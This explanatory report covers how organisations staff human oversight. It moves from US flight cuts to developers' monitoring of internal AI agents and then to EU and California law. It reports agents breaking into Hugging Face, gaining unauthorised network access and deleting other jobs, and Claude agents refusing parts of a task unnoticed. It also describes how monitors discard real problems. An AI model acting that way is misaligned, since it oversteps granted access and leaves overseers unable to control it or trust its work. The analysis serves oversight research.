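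The shutdown ended on 12 November. FAA's *Cancellation of Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations* (2025) explains that staffing had begun to return to normal before the cuts reached 10%, so the agency held them at 6% and then lowered them to 3%. It lifted the last restrictions at 6 a.m. on 17 November, ten days after the order took effect.

Airlines cancelled more than 10,000 flights in that period, according to *Delta took $200 million hit from longest government shutdown in history* (Yamat, 2025). Delta's $200 million loss covers the whole 43-day shutdown, including bookings that customers put off, so it overstates what the order alone cost the airline. Airlines for America's *New Data Shows Huge Impact of the Government Shutdown on Airlines* (2025) estimated that a 10% cut would cost the US economy $285 million to $580 million a day. That estimate comes from the airlines' lobby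 group, and the cut never reached 10%.

By the same group's count, its members cancelled 3,756 flights because of controller staffing from 7 to 9 November. The mandatory cuts accounted for 60% of these, and the other 1,500 or so were cancelled because controllers were missing on the day. Such cancellations come with no warning, whereas under the order airlines chose their cuts a week ahead once the scheme was running. If a shortage is going to reduce the service anyway, a planned reduction is easier on the public.

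It is not known whether the cuts made flying safer. The FAA (2025) reported that staffing triggers, its term for alerts about shortages at particular facilities, fell from a record 81 on 8 November to 11 three days later. Fewer flights may have contributed to the fall, but controllers were also returning to work, and the count does not measure safety.

Associated Press' *FAA launches investigation into US airlines over flight cuts* (2025) reports that the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, mentioned planes flying too close together and more runway incursions, but had not shared the specific data behind the order to cut flights. Bloomberg Government's *House Democrats Seek Data Behind FAA's Shutdown Flight Cuts* (2025) reports that 26 members of Congress wrote to ask for more information. Airline executives called the decision political and argued that the FAA should have cut flights only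 where controllers were short, according to reporting by The Air Current quoted on the travel blog Live and Let's Fly. The airlines had money at stake, but without the data nobody outside the government could show that the executives were wrong.

Airlines also stopped making the full required cuts as the emergency faded. On 14 November they cancelled 2% of US departures, although the order required a 6% cut at the 40 airports. On the last full day they cancelled 0.25% of flights at those airports instead of 3%, according to Reuters' *FAA closes probe into airline compliance with shutdown flight cuts* (2026). The FAA could have sought up to $75,000 for each excess flight, but it closed its investigation without seeking fines. It found all but one airline in "substantial compliance" and gave that one a warning.

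### Matching the work to the staff

The cuts follow the principle that an organisation should run only as much activity as the people on duty can oversee. A deployer can work out this amount if it knows its offered load. The table does so for the earlier request desk, where each request takes five minutes, and keeps the average wait at or below the normal 0.8 minutes.

| Overseers on duty | Staff lost | Requests per hour the desk can take | Cut in requests |
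|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | None | 60 | None |
| 6 | 14% | 49 | 18% |
| 5 | 29% | 38 | 37% |
| 4 | 43% | 28 | 53% |

To keep waits at their usual length, requests have to fall by a larger percentage than staff, because a smaller team has more trouble handling requests that arrive close together. If a deployer parks 14% of its vehicles when 14% of its overseers are absent, waits will still be longer than usual.

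A deployer may be able to park fewer vehicles if it chooses them well. If a tenth of the vehicles work in a difficult district and send a third of all requests, withdrawing those vehicles cuts the load by a third. The airline executives made much the same argument for targeted cuts. A deployer can make this choice only if it records where its requests come from.

Restricting an AI system to low-risk tasks also shortens the queue and makes the remaining mistakes less serious. A coding agent could keep writing tests while the deployer suspends its permission to change live databases. But the risky tasks may be the ones customers need most.

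Conklin and colleagues propose a design for a submarine's security display in which the AI system keeps handling every kind of alert, but software passes on fewer of the low-value ones when the operator is busy. The low-risk alerts it holds back then have no live overseer. For a serious alert, the operator might check only the riskiest step in the system's reasoning instead of all of it.

They acknowledge that this could teach operators to rubber-stamp the system's decisions. Their design therefore stores every alert the software handled alone for later audit, and regularly sends the operator a sample to review. Nobody has yet tested the design on real operators. It also depends on the software's estimate of risk, so if the software wrongly rates an alert as harmless, the mistake will be hidden from the operator.

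### When stopping causes harm

Some systems cannot safely reduce their activity when their overseers are overloaded. A submarine crew is busiest in shallow, crowded water, which is also where an intrusion into its network would do the most damage, so switching off the security system then would be a mistake. A hospital that suspends an AI tool for reading scans sends the work back to radiologists, who may be the same people who were too busy to check the tool. The San Francisco blackout showed that robotaxis can obstruct an ambulance when they stop.

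Nuclear regulators have accepted some extra fatigue in unusual circumstances. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was prepared to exempt plants from its limits on working hours if they managed fatigue in other ways, because the country needed reliable electricity. The limits also lapse when a plant declares an emergency. The law firm Pillsbury describes a 2026 proposal that would let plants use alternative fatigue controls for up to 60 days when outside conditions force staff to stay on site.

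A rough calculation can help with less extreme cases. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs an hour, 10 of them faulty, and tired overseers miss five of the faults instead of the usual three. If each miss costs $500, the missed faults now cost $2,500 an hour instead of $1,500. Stopping the system would avoid that whole cost, so the organisation should stop if an hour's output is worth less than $2,500. If the output is worth $10,000, it should carry on while it looks for more staff. The overseers' tiredness changes the decision only if the output is worth between $1,500 and $2,500.

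Organisations can apply this calculation to each task separately. They seldom know the figures so precisely, though, and an average is a bad guide when a single miss could be catastrophic. A task that was barely worth its risk with a rested team should stop first, while an essential service might continue even with a tired one.

Stopping also takes staff time. Somebody has to bring vehicles back, finish half-completed jobs and answer the people who depended on the service. If an organisation waits until its overseers are overwhelmed, nobody will be free to do this. The organisation should decide beforehand what to stop when the desk falls to six people and what else to stop at five, and let the shift manager act on those limits without asking permission. Otherwise, the manager has to weigh a sure loss of revenue against a fault that may never happen, probably at the end of a long shift.

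## How do AI developers staff the oversight of their own agents?

AI developers make heavy use of their own agents inside the company to write code and run experiments. They also test new models by giving them long tasks in closed environments. No team could read everything the agents do, so software screens it first and passes a small part to human reviewers. Developers can therefore change the reviewers' workload by adjusting the software.

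### From log to reviewer

The process starts with a log of the agent's instructions, its actions and, usually, its written reasoning. If nobody logs a run, later steps can't catch problems in it.

Automated monitors read the agents' logs. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company was using internally, describes two monitors, both built on another Claude model. The first reads only the agent's output, and it covers all output that contains extended reasoning from the most common agent tools. The second also reads the agent's instructions. It covers a quarter of the exchanges in which those tools take an action, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. Each monitor flags about 1% of what it reads.

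A second layer of software removes common kinds of false alarm and summarises the rest. It discards 95% of the second monitor's flags. Researchers who specialise in controlling AI systems then read about 50 runs a week. If they find something strange, they report it on Anthropic's internal Slack, and staff decide how much effort to put into investigating it. The company is less likely to investigate a failure that is rare and has no clear path to a major incident.

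All of this happens after the agent has acted. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a faster process for its internal coding agents. AINews reports that software rates the severity of each interaction within 30 minutes of its end and alerts two teams, Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response and Investigation, to possible anomalies. But an agent can delete a database in seconds, so even a 30-minute delay can be too long to prevent damage.

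Sometimes the monitor can interrupt the agent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that behaved in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused internal access, then restored some of it with a monitor that follows a whole run. According to IT Brief UK, if the monitor pauses a session, the user reviews the case and decides whether the model should continue. This needs few extra staff, and the user probably knows the task better than a central team would. But the user also wants the task finished, and may get used to clicking "continue", as other people who approve agents' actions seem to.

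### What the companies disclose about reviewers

Anthropic's account of its monitoring gives the number of runs that people read. It omits how many people read them, what hours they work, how they are trained and how soon they see a flagged run. The company removed some passages from the public version, and those passages may contain some of this information.

OpenAI gives more detail about response times in its technical report on a July 2026 incident, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Under OpenAI's new rules, monitors should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

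| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | AI control researchers | Safety, security and research teams |
| Number of reviewers | None disclosed | None disclosed |
| Amount of review | About 50 runs a week | None disclosed |
| Hours of cover | None disclosed | Round the clock for the most severe alerts |
| Training or testing of reviewers | None disclosed | None disclosed |
| Time until staff hear of a problem | None disclosed | Goal of 30 minutes |
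| Time allowed for a decision | None disclosed | 30 minutes, then pause |

OpenAI's times are targets, and the company has not published how often its staff meet them. Its plan also does not specify how many people are on call or what happens if several severe alerts arrive together. Waymo has disclosed much more about its remote assistants, including the number on duty, where they work and how they qualify.

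### Reviewing 30,000 agents

Suppose a developer runs 30,000 agents around the clock. Each agent takes 20 actions an hour, the monitor flags 0.1% of actions, and a person needs three minutes to review each flag. All of these figures are assumptions. The agents would take 600,000 actions an hour, and the monitor would flag 600 of them. Reviewing those flags would take 30 person-hours, so 30 reviewers would have to be working at all times. At 5.25 people per post, that requires about 158 staff.

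| Share of actions flagged | Flags per hour | Reviewers busy | Staff at 5.25 per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 60 | 3 | 16 |
| 0.1% | 600 | 30 | 158 |
| 1% | 6,000 | 300 | 1,575 |

Changing the flag rate tenfold affects staffing as much as changing the number of agents tenfold, but it is much easier to do. An engineer could adjust the monitor's threshold in an afternoon and raise or lower the number of reviewers needed by more than a thousand. A manager who is short of reviewers will be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive, and the queue will then look manageable even if some of the discarded flags pointed to real problems.

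Thirty reviewers on duty would have no spare capacity. By the Erlang C formula, 33 would keep the average wait to about half a minute and require a total staff of 174. But agents built on the same model tend to behave similarly, so many may be flagged at the same time. If all 30,000 triggered the monitor once in the same hour, 33 reviewers could handle only 60 flags an hour beyond the usual load and would need about 500 hours, or three weeks, to clear the backlog. Software that grouped identical flags could greatly shorten this, provided that the flags really were identical.

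Three minutes per flag is probably optimistic. Anthropic notes that staff often use Mythos Preview for tasks lasting an hour or a day. A reviewer might have to read much of the run to judge whether an agent had permission to delete a file. At 15 minutes per flag, the middle row of the table would require 150 busy reviewers and 788 staff.

Anthropic's 50 runs a week are far fewer than the example's 100,000 or so weekly flags. Even at an hour each, reviewing the runs would take 50 hours a week, which is less than two people's work. The units differ, since one run contains many actions and Anthropic's software summarises the flagged ones. Still, a few people can operate such a system only because software classifies nearly everything as harmless.

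### OpenAI's alerts before and after the breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026 while taking a test of their ability to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's staff had several chances to recognise what the agents were doing, and the company's technical report describes what people knew and did.

| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
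| Late May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules | The report describes no immediate response |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a test in progress | On-call staff advised that it did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed an outage, and responders found that an internal service was compromised | They took the service offline and restricted access; testing resumed on 7 July |
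| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Another alert pointed to unexpected behaviour in a test | Responders investigated and began to contain it |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face found that the same stolen credentials appeared in both investigations | OpenAI told Hugging Face of the likely link and blocked the test |

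OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own agents until a week after it ended, although it had alerts. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* emphasises that a team had seen models reaching the internet in late May and that the June alert did not stop the test.

In its report, OpenAI does not attribute the delay to a shortage of people, on weekends or otherwise, although the intrusion began on a weekend and all three alerts came on weekends. On 27 June, responders traced the alert to the right test. On 5 July, they responded the same day by taking the compromised service offline.

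The larger problem seems to have been that people who knew part of what was happening did not know the rest. OpenAI writes that, in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not appreciate the existence or significance of the agents' messages. One of its teams had seen such messages in May. Another on-call engineer with the same information might well have made the same decision on 27 June, but one who knew about the May messages would have had a better reason to stop the test.

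OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research analysed the incident at OpenAI's request, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The sighting in May, the decision in June and the response from 19 July fall outside those dates, so the main account of how staff handled them is OpenAI's own.

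After staff decided to stop the model, they still had to find every copy of it. OpenAI reported shutting down all work involving the model family by 23 July, then finding another version and shutting it down on 29 July. The authority to stop a system is less useful to someone who does not know where the system is running. OpenAI is now building tools that can find and halt tests by type of task, agent or workload.

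### Problems that Anthropic found late

Anthropic discovered some of its own incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search. On 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking security tests in another company's environment, where somebody had left internet access open by mistake. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found some that its first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January.

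The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, uses these incidents to question the company's confidence that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour. He notes that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in the tests and that the company noticed only when it looked back. This is a strong objection to claims about the company's agents as a whole, but a weaker one to its monitoring of internal coding agents, because that system did not cover most tests. Anthropic acknowledges this gap in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It watched some high-risk tests live, but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

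It is unclear whether anyone was responsible for reviewing the test environment's network logs. US Representative Casar's office asked Anthropic whether anybody had seen unusual traffic before 23 July and who, if anyone, had the job of reviewing the logs. According to the office's follow-up letter, Anthropic's first reply did not address the question. If no one had that job, extra staff elsewhere in the company would not have helped.

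A similar gap appeared inside Anthropic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the official document, describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Neither the employee's AI use nor the agents that the first agent started were monitored. One of those agents deleted many other jobs, and staff noticed because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Webull reports another case in which Claude agents refused parts of a task and nobody realised until a manual review three days later.

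### Pauses and reassigned engineers

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside security tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. For several weeks it also suspended higher-risk training environments, which are sets of tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards. Most of this training has resumed, but some environments remain paused until a person can review them, so the number of reviewers may now affect how quickly training proceeds.

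Anthropic also introduced a live monitor for its security tests. If a model tries to escape the test or unexpectedly gains internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, who no longer has to act in time to prevent the damage. Anthropic asks its outside testers to use live monitors too, and it has extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

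Anthropic's largest known reassignment of staff came before these incidents. In early April, the company began moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. As part of the wider effort, the company reduced standing access to sensitive systems and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default.

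Anthropic does not describe these engineers as reviewers. If all 150 had been assigned to review, they could have filled about 28 posts around the clock, slightly fewer than the example of 30,000 agents requires, and those posts would have been empty once they left. A network block stays in effect after the engineer who set it up returns to product work. For a developer that can borrow people for only a few months, setting up such controls is probably a better use of them, though somebody still has to review what the remaining controls flag.

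Anthropic had also run into a staffing limit in its training work. By spring 2026 it was creating training environments faster than it could check them, and a person had to rule on each one that software flagged. In April it froze changes to the environments for about a month while it rebuilt the process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after they were fixed. Like the flight cuts during the US government shutdown, the freeze brought incoming work closer to what the staff could handle.

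More reviewers would not have solved everything. Anthropic found that people had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for too long. It does not say whether they were rushed, lacked the necessary knowledge or had grown used to false alarms. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which should catch more faults but will probably make each review longer.

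OpenAI now expects on-call staff to pause a test after an alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, under the previous rules, staff let a test continue after linking an alert to unexpected activity by agents. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test if nobody answered a page, which would give the system a safe state when staff are absent or overwhelmed. But each false alarm that staff can't resolve in time now interrupts somebody's research, so they may feel pressure to clear alerts quickly.

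OpenAI is also expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning and aims to cover every task in which a model can use tools. It claims that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it comes from OpenAI's own test against an incident it already understood, and the page would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. OpenAI also stopped training and using the model behind most of the breach. According to the letter from Casar's office, the company put its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards.

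### Do monitors replace people?

Only software can realistically review the largest volumes of transcripts. After discovering its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. At three minutes per transcript, human review of the 9.2 million would have taken 460,000 hours, or about 276 years for one person working 32 hours a week. The search found all four known incidents again.

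Monitors reduce reviewers' work by a smaller proportion than they reduce flags, because the cases they leave for people are likely to be harder. In the earlier example, 600 flags an hour at three minutes each kept 30 reviewers busy. Suppose a second monitor removes 95% of the flags, leaving 30 an hour. If these still take three minutes each, one or two people can handle them. If each takes half an hour, because the reviewer has to reconstruct a long run and ask its user what they intended, the developer needs 15 reviewers. If each takes an hour, the developer needs 30 again, probably with more expertise.

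Nobody has published the times that would show where a real developer falls in this range, but code review at Anthropic offers a hint. The Decoder, reporting on Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, writes that human code review has become a bottleneck at the company. AI has made code quicker to produce, so people have more of it to review. Reviewing code is different from investigating a suspicious agent, but both require a person to understand what the agent has done.

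Filtering could make reviewers better at noticing real problems by making those problems less rare among the cases they see, provided the filter doesn't remove them. Anthropic planted five transcripts from a security exercise in a day's traffic, and the second layer of software forwarded four. With only five transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the share forwarded runs from about 38% to 96%. The company did not run the same test on the other monitor's second layer.

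Results from real work were less encouraging. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The first monitor stage flagged both incidents, but the second did not pass them on to researchers, probably because it focused on more dangerous kinds of behaviour. Even well-rested reviewers would have missed both, because they saw only what the second stage passed on.

Developers therefore need people to check the monitors as well as the agents. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from important training and testing settings. They chose a substantial minority of these transcripts by random sampling, text searches or other methods that did not depend on a model's scores. A short-staffed team can easily cut this work, because nothing in the review queue shows that it has stopped.

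The number of runs queued for human review is a poor guide to how many reviewers a developer needs. Anthropic's April update and the commentary on its August report both put the queue at about 50 runs a week. Anthropic does not explain this figure, which may reflect how much its researchers can read rather than how much goes wrong. Reading a random sample of discarded flags would give better evidence of how many reviewers are needed.

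In the example, the second monitor discards about 96,000 flags a week. A person could read 200 of them in ten hours, at three minutes each. If all 200 were harmless, the upper limit at 95% confidence would be 1.5% of the discarded flags, so more than 1,400 a week could still be real problems. After a year of samples with no real problems, that limit would fall to about 28 a week, but only if the monitor hadn't changed. Anthropic regularly updates its filters without measuring how many real problems the new versions miss, so a developer that worked this way would have to restart the count after each update.

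## What does the law require of oversight staffing?

Neither the European Union nor California sets a general minimum number of overseers for AI systems. EU law lists the qualities that overseers of certain systems must have and lets each deployer decide how many to employ. California legislators considered a fixed staffing ratio for driverless vehicles but dropped it, and the state's rules mainly set how quickly a company must respond.

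### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets detailed oversight duties only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that mark exams, rank job applicants or help to run critical infrastructure.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the law as amended in July 2026, the developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it in a safe state. The developer builds some oversight measures into the system and identifies others for the deployer to carry out.

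Article 14 also requires that overseers can "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This is a low standard, because a developer might satisfy the wording by putting a general warning in the manual, without improving anyone's performance. In Skitka's flight experiment, a general instruction to verify the automated aid's output made no reliable difference.

Article 14 sets a minimum number of overseers only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. A deployer cannot act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate.

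The second check can nearly double the number of overseers a desk needs. If a desk receives 60 matches an hour and each check takes five minutes, the second check raises the offered load from five to ten, and the desk needs 13 overseers on duty instead of seven to keep waits as short as before. The benefit depends on what "separately" means, because a second reviewer who copies the first adds nothing. Article 14 does not specify whether the second person may see the first one's answer.

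The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to give oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the oversight measures the developer has indicated. The copy cited here dates from May 2026, before the latest amendments took effect.

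Neither paragraph sets a staffing ratio, a maximum shift or an interval for requalification. Suppose a deployer has one well-trained reviewer check 10,000 decisions a day, with full authority to override any of them. In an eight-hour shift, the reviewer would have less than three seconds for each decision. The reviewer has competence, training and authority, so a regulator who objected would have to argue that "necessary support" includes enough time and enough colleagues. This reading seems sensible, especially as Article 14 is meant to make oversight effective, but "support" is vague enough for a deployer to dispute it.

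A developer could also set a numerical requirement for oversight in the instructions for use, which deployers must follow. If the instructions for an exam-marking system required at least two minutes of review per script, a deployer would arguably have to provide enough reviewer time. It could choose whether to hire more reviewers or mark fewer exams, because deployers are free to organise their own resources. But such instructions make the product more expensive to use, so developers have a commercial reason to avoid them.

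Many overseers of AI systems fall outside Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a handful of the Act's provisions apply to AI in certain regulated products, and neither article is among them. These products include motor vehicles, so a robotaxi company's remote assistants in Europe would come mainly under vehicle law. Overseers of coding agents usually fall outside the two articles as well, because software development is not one of the high-risk areas listed in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*.

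### Later deadlines and a weaker training duty

Deployers do not have to comply with Article 26 yet. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products.

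Systems already in service on those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that installs a tool for ranking applicants in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design might therefore never have to meet the staffing duty. Mayer Brown considers it unclear whether the postponement also covers public authorities.

The Omnibus also weakened Article 4, which covers training for staff who work with any AI system, high-risk or not. Developers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level of AI literacy" among these staff. They now have to take measures to support the development of that literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The Commission had wanted to remove the direct duty, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping it in this softer form,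 according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

An employer could probably satisfy Article 4 by giving its overseers a good course, even if some of them fail it. The same course might not satisfy Article 26, which concerns the competence of the people the employer assigns to oversight.

Guidance may eventually clarify deployers' duties. In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission planned to issue guidelines on the obligations of developers and deployers during 2026, but it does not appear to have published them by late November. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment. Some deployers must complete this assessment before they use a high-risk system, and Article 27 requires them to describe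 how they will implement human oversight. The final template would be a natural place to ask how many overseers they will have and how much work each will do.

### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety and security chapter, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), covers serious risks that could spread widely.

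Under Measure 8.2 of the code, a developer must give the people responsible for managing these risks appropriate human, financial and computational resources, along with access to information and knowledge. This summary comes from *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) by DG CNECT, the Commission department in charge of digital policy. It gives no minimum number of staff and no method for deciding what is appropriate.

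Whether the measure covers people who review flagged agent runs depends on how a developer assigns responsibility. The code distinguishes four responsibilities: risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists relevant operational teams and internal auditors among those who can hold these responsibilities. A team that investigates dangerous behaviour by agents would fit under support and monitoring. If the team held that responsibility, a developer that left it with a permanent backlog would have trouble calling the team's human resources appropriate.

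A developer could also try to meet the measure by using computing power to run automated monitors. But these monitors can shorten the queue by discarding real problems as well as false alarms, and the number of reviewers alone would not show which they had discarded.

Developers must describe in their safety frameworks how they allocate the four responsibilities. DG CNECT mentions no similar duty to publish how many people hold them. It focuses on allocation because it sees the greatest need for clarification there. That choice is debatable, since a company can name the person in charge of monitoring far more easily than it can work out how many reviewers are appropriate.

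### California's rules for driverless vehicles

California has gone further, though only for vehicles. On 28 April 2026, the California DMV announced rules that include licence qualifications, permits and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The announcement does not mention a staffing ratio.

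Since 1 July 2026, companies with driverless vehicles in California have also had to answer an emergency telephone line within 30 seconds, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). The same limit applies when a police officer or firefighter uses the voice link in a vehicle. The person who answers must know the situation of the company's vehicles and be able to immobilise a car, move it as an official directs or let the official move it. The rule sets no limit on how long that person then takes to solve the problem.

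A small team can meet the 30-second limit. During the San Francisco blackout, dispatchers' calls to Waymo's hotline would have filled only about half of one person's time (an offered load of 0.5), even if the dispatchers had spent all their time on the line talking instead of mostly on hold. By the Erlang C formula, three people with no other work would answer nearly 99% of such calls within 30 seconds. The true load was probably higher, since other people may have called and emergency calls bunch together. But by Waymo's account, a surge in requests from its cars had delayed its answers to the hotline. If the same people handle both the cars' requests and the hotline, a company can miss the limit even when it gets few emergency calls.

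Senate Bill 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, keeps the 30-second limit and adds further duties from 1 July 2028. Its author, Senator Dave Cortese, originally wanted at least one remote assistant or driver on duty for every three passenger vehicles. By June the proposed minimum was one for every five, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), contains no ratio, although GovBuddy's own summary still gives 1:3. The legislature's digest, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), doesn't mention a ratio either.

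| | March 2026 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum ratio of remote staff to passenger vehicles | 1:3 | None |
| Who must be in the United States | Remote drivers, remote assistants and local technicians | Remote drivers |
| When a technician must reach the scene | Within 10 minutes | Immediate dispatch; the DMV must set guideline times by July 2028 |
| Records | Staffing, assignments and response times | Technicians' response times and the company's responses to incidents |

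The final law drops the ratio but still requires a company to have enough remote workers to "immediately respond to all calls or incidents for which their support is requested". The only exception is for wider telecommunications failures outside the company's control that cut off a vehicle's mobile connection. A power cut that turns off traffic lights would not qualify by itself. If the law had been in force during the blackout, Waymo's slow responses to its cars would probably have breached it, unless the mobile network had also failed.

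Nobody can comply with this duty if it is read literally, because requests arrive at random and any team of fixed size will sometimes have everyone busy. A regulator or court will have to decide how long an answer can take and still count as given "immediately", and how many late answers are tolerable.

The law also requires enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that could run at once. This requirement covers network connections, not people. The company works out the maximum from its own design, hazard analysis and capacity planning. The request desk with 60 five-minute requests an hour averages about five sessions at once, but 15 if requests triple. A company that planned only for ordinary days could therefore set its maximum far too low for a blackout.

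The weakened location requirement matters most to Waymo, about half of whose assistants work in the Philippines. The legislature still says in its opening findings that public safety requires anyone "providing remote input" to a vehicle to be in the United States, because a long connection can delay communication. But the binding section applies only to remote drivers, who brake, steer or accelerate in real time. Waymo says it has none, so it can keep its overseas assistants under this law.

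SB 1246 is stricter about local technicians, who go to a stranded vehicle in person. A company must have enough of them to dispatch one immediately after a crash, an obstruction or an official request. When the DMV sets its guideline times, it must consider the size and concentration of each fleet, including whether the company can handle several incidents at once, which is close to a staffing requirement for an emergency like San Francisco's.

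### Ratios, response times and general duties

An inspector can check a fixed ratio by counting people and vehicles. A ratio also forces a company to keep spare capacity for events it failed to predict. At 1:3, the 829 Waymo cars that spent time in San Francisco's blackout area would have had about 276 assistants. Two months later, the company reported about 70 for its entire fleet. Cortese told the California Senate Committee on Transportation that emergency crews could not wait for understaffed remote operators, and the crews would have had little reason to wait if there had been 276 assistants.

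That capacity would be very expensive. A 1:3 ratio across all 3,000 of Waymo's cars would require 1,000 assistants on duty and, at 5.25 people per post, a staff of 5,250 instead of nearly 370. Most would have almost nothing to do on a normal day. Reason Foundation, a think tank that opposed the bill, objects in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that the ratio had no connection to measures such as requests per hour, trip or mile. A company that halved the number of requests from its cars would still need just as many assistants.

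The objection is convincing for assistants who only answer requests. It is weaker where people watch continuously, because each extra vehicle takes some attention even if it never sends a request. Fixed minimums also make sense where one absence could leave nobody in charge. US nuclear plants, for example, must have a set number of licensed operators on every shift. This is the nearest working example of a fixed ratio here, though it concerns reactors and not AI.

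A response-time rule is tied more closely to what the public needs. The company can meet it by hiring people, improving its software or running fewer vehicles, and the number of staff it needs rises automatically when its cars need more help. But the time limit is incomplete unless the regulator also specifies how often the company must meet it. For the desk with a normal load of five, a 30-second limit could require anywhere from eight to 13 overseers.

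| Share of requests answered within 30 seconds | Overseers on duty | Staff at 5.25 per post |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 42 |
| 95% | 10 | 53 |
| 99% | 11 | 58 |
| 99.9% | 13 | 69 |
| All, without exception | No number is enough | No number is enough |

If a regulator measures the share over a year, a company can answer slowly throughout a blackout and still report 99%, because a few bad hours hardly affect the total. A rule that applied to each hour separately would reveal the delays.

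A fast answer can also be wrong. The Waymo assistant who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin could have met any time limit. When nobody is waiting for an answer, as in an audit of last week's decisions, a response-time rule would be useless or would encourage rushing.

General duties, such as those in Article 26 and Measure 8.2, can cover authority, skill and fatigue, which staffing ratios and review times don't measure. They also suit a law that applies to both exam marking and power grids, because legislators could not write a sensible ratio for every use. The deployer knows how much work its system creates, so it can calculate the staff it needs better than legislators can.

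Under a general duty to provide adequate staffing, a deployer can call almost any number of overseers adequate until something goes wrong. An AI regulator could address this by approving a staffing plan based on an analysis of the work, as under newer US nuclear rules. It could ask for the expected number of requests, the handling time and the surge that the deployer has planned for. This would keep the flexibility of a general duty while giving the regulator specific commitments to check. For systems that stop until a person responds, it would be worth adding a response-time limit and the share of requests that must meet it.

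### Can a duty to oversee do harm?

All these rules assume that having people oversee AI makes it safer. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, challenged this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them, so requiring oversight gives a false sense of security. The requirement helps governments justify flawed or controversial algorithms and lets agencies and developers shift the blame for errors to the human overseers.

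Australia's Robodebt scheme fits his argument. A rule requiring human reviewers would have changed little, because the scheme already had them, yet many debt notices went out without proper review.

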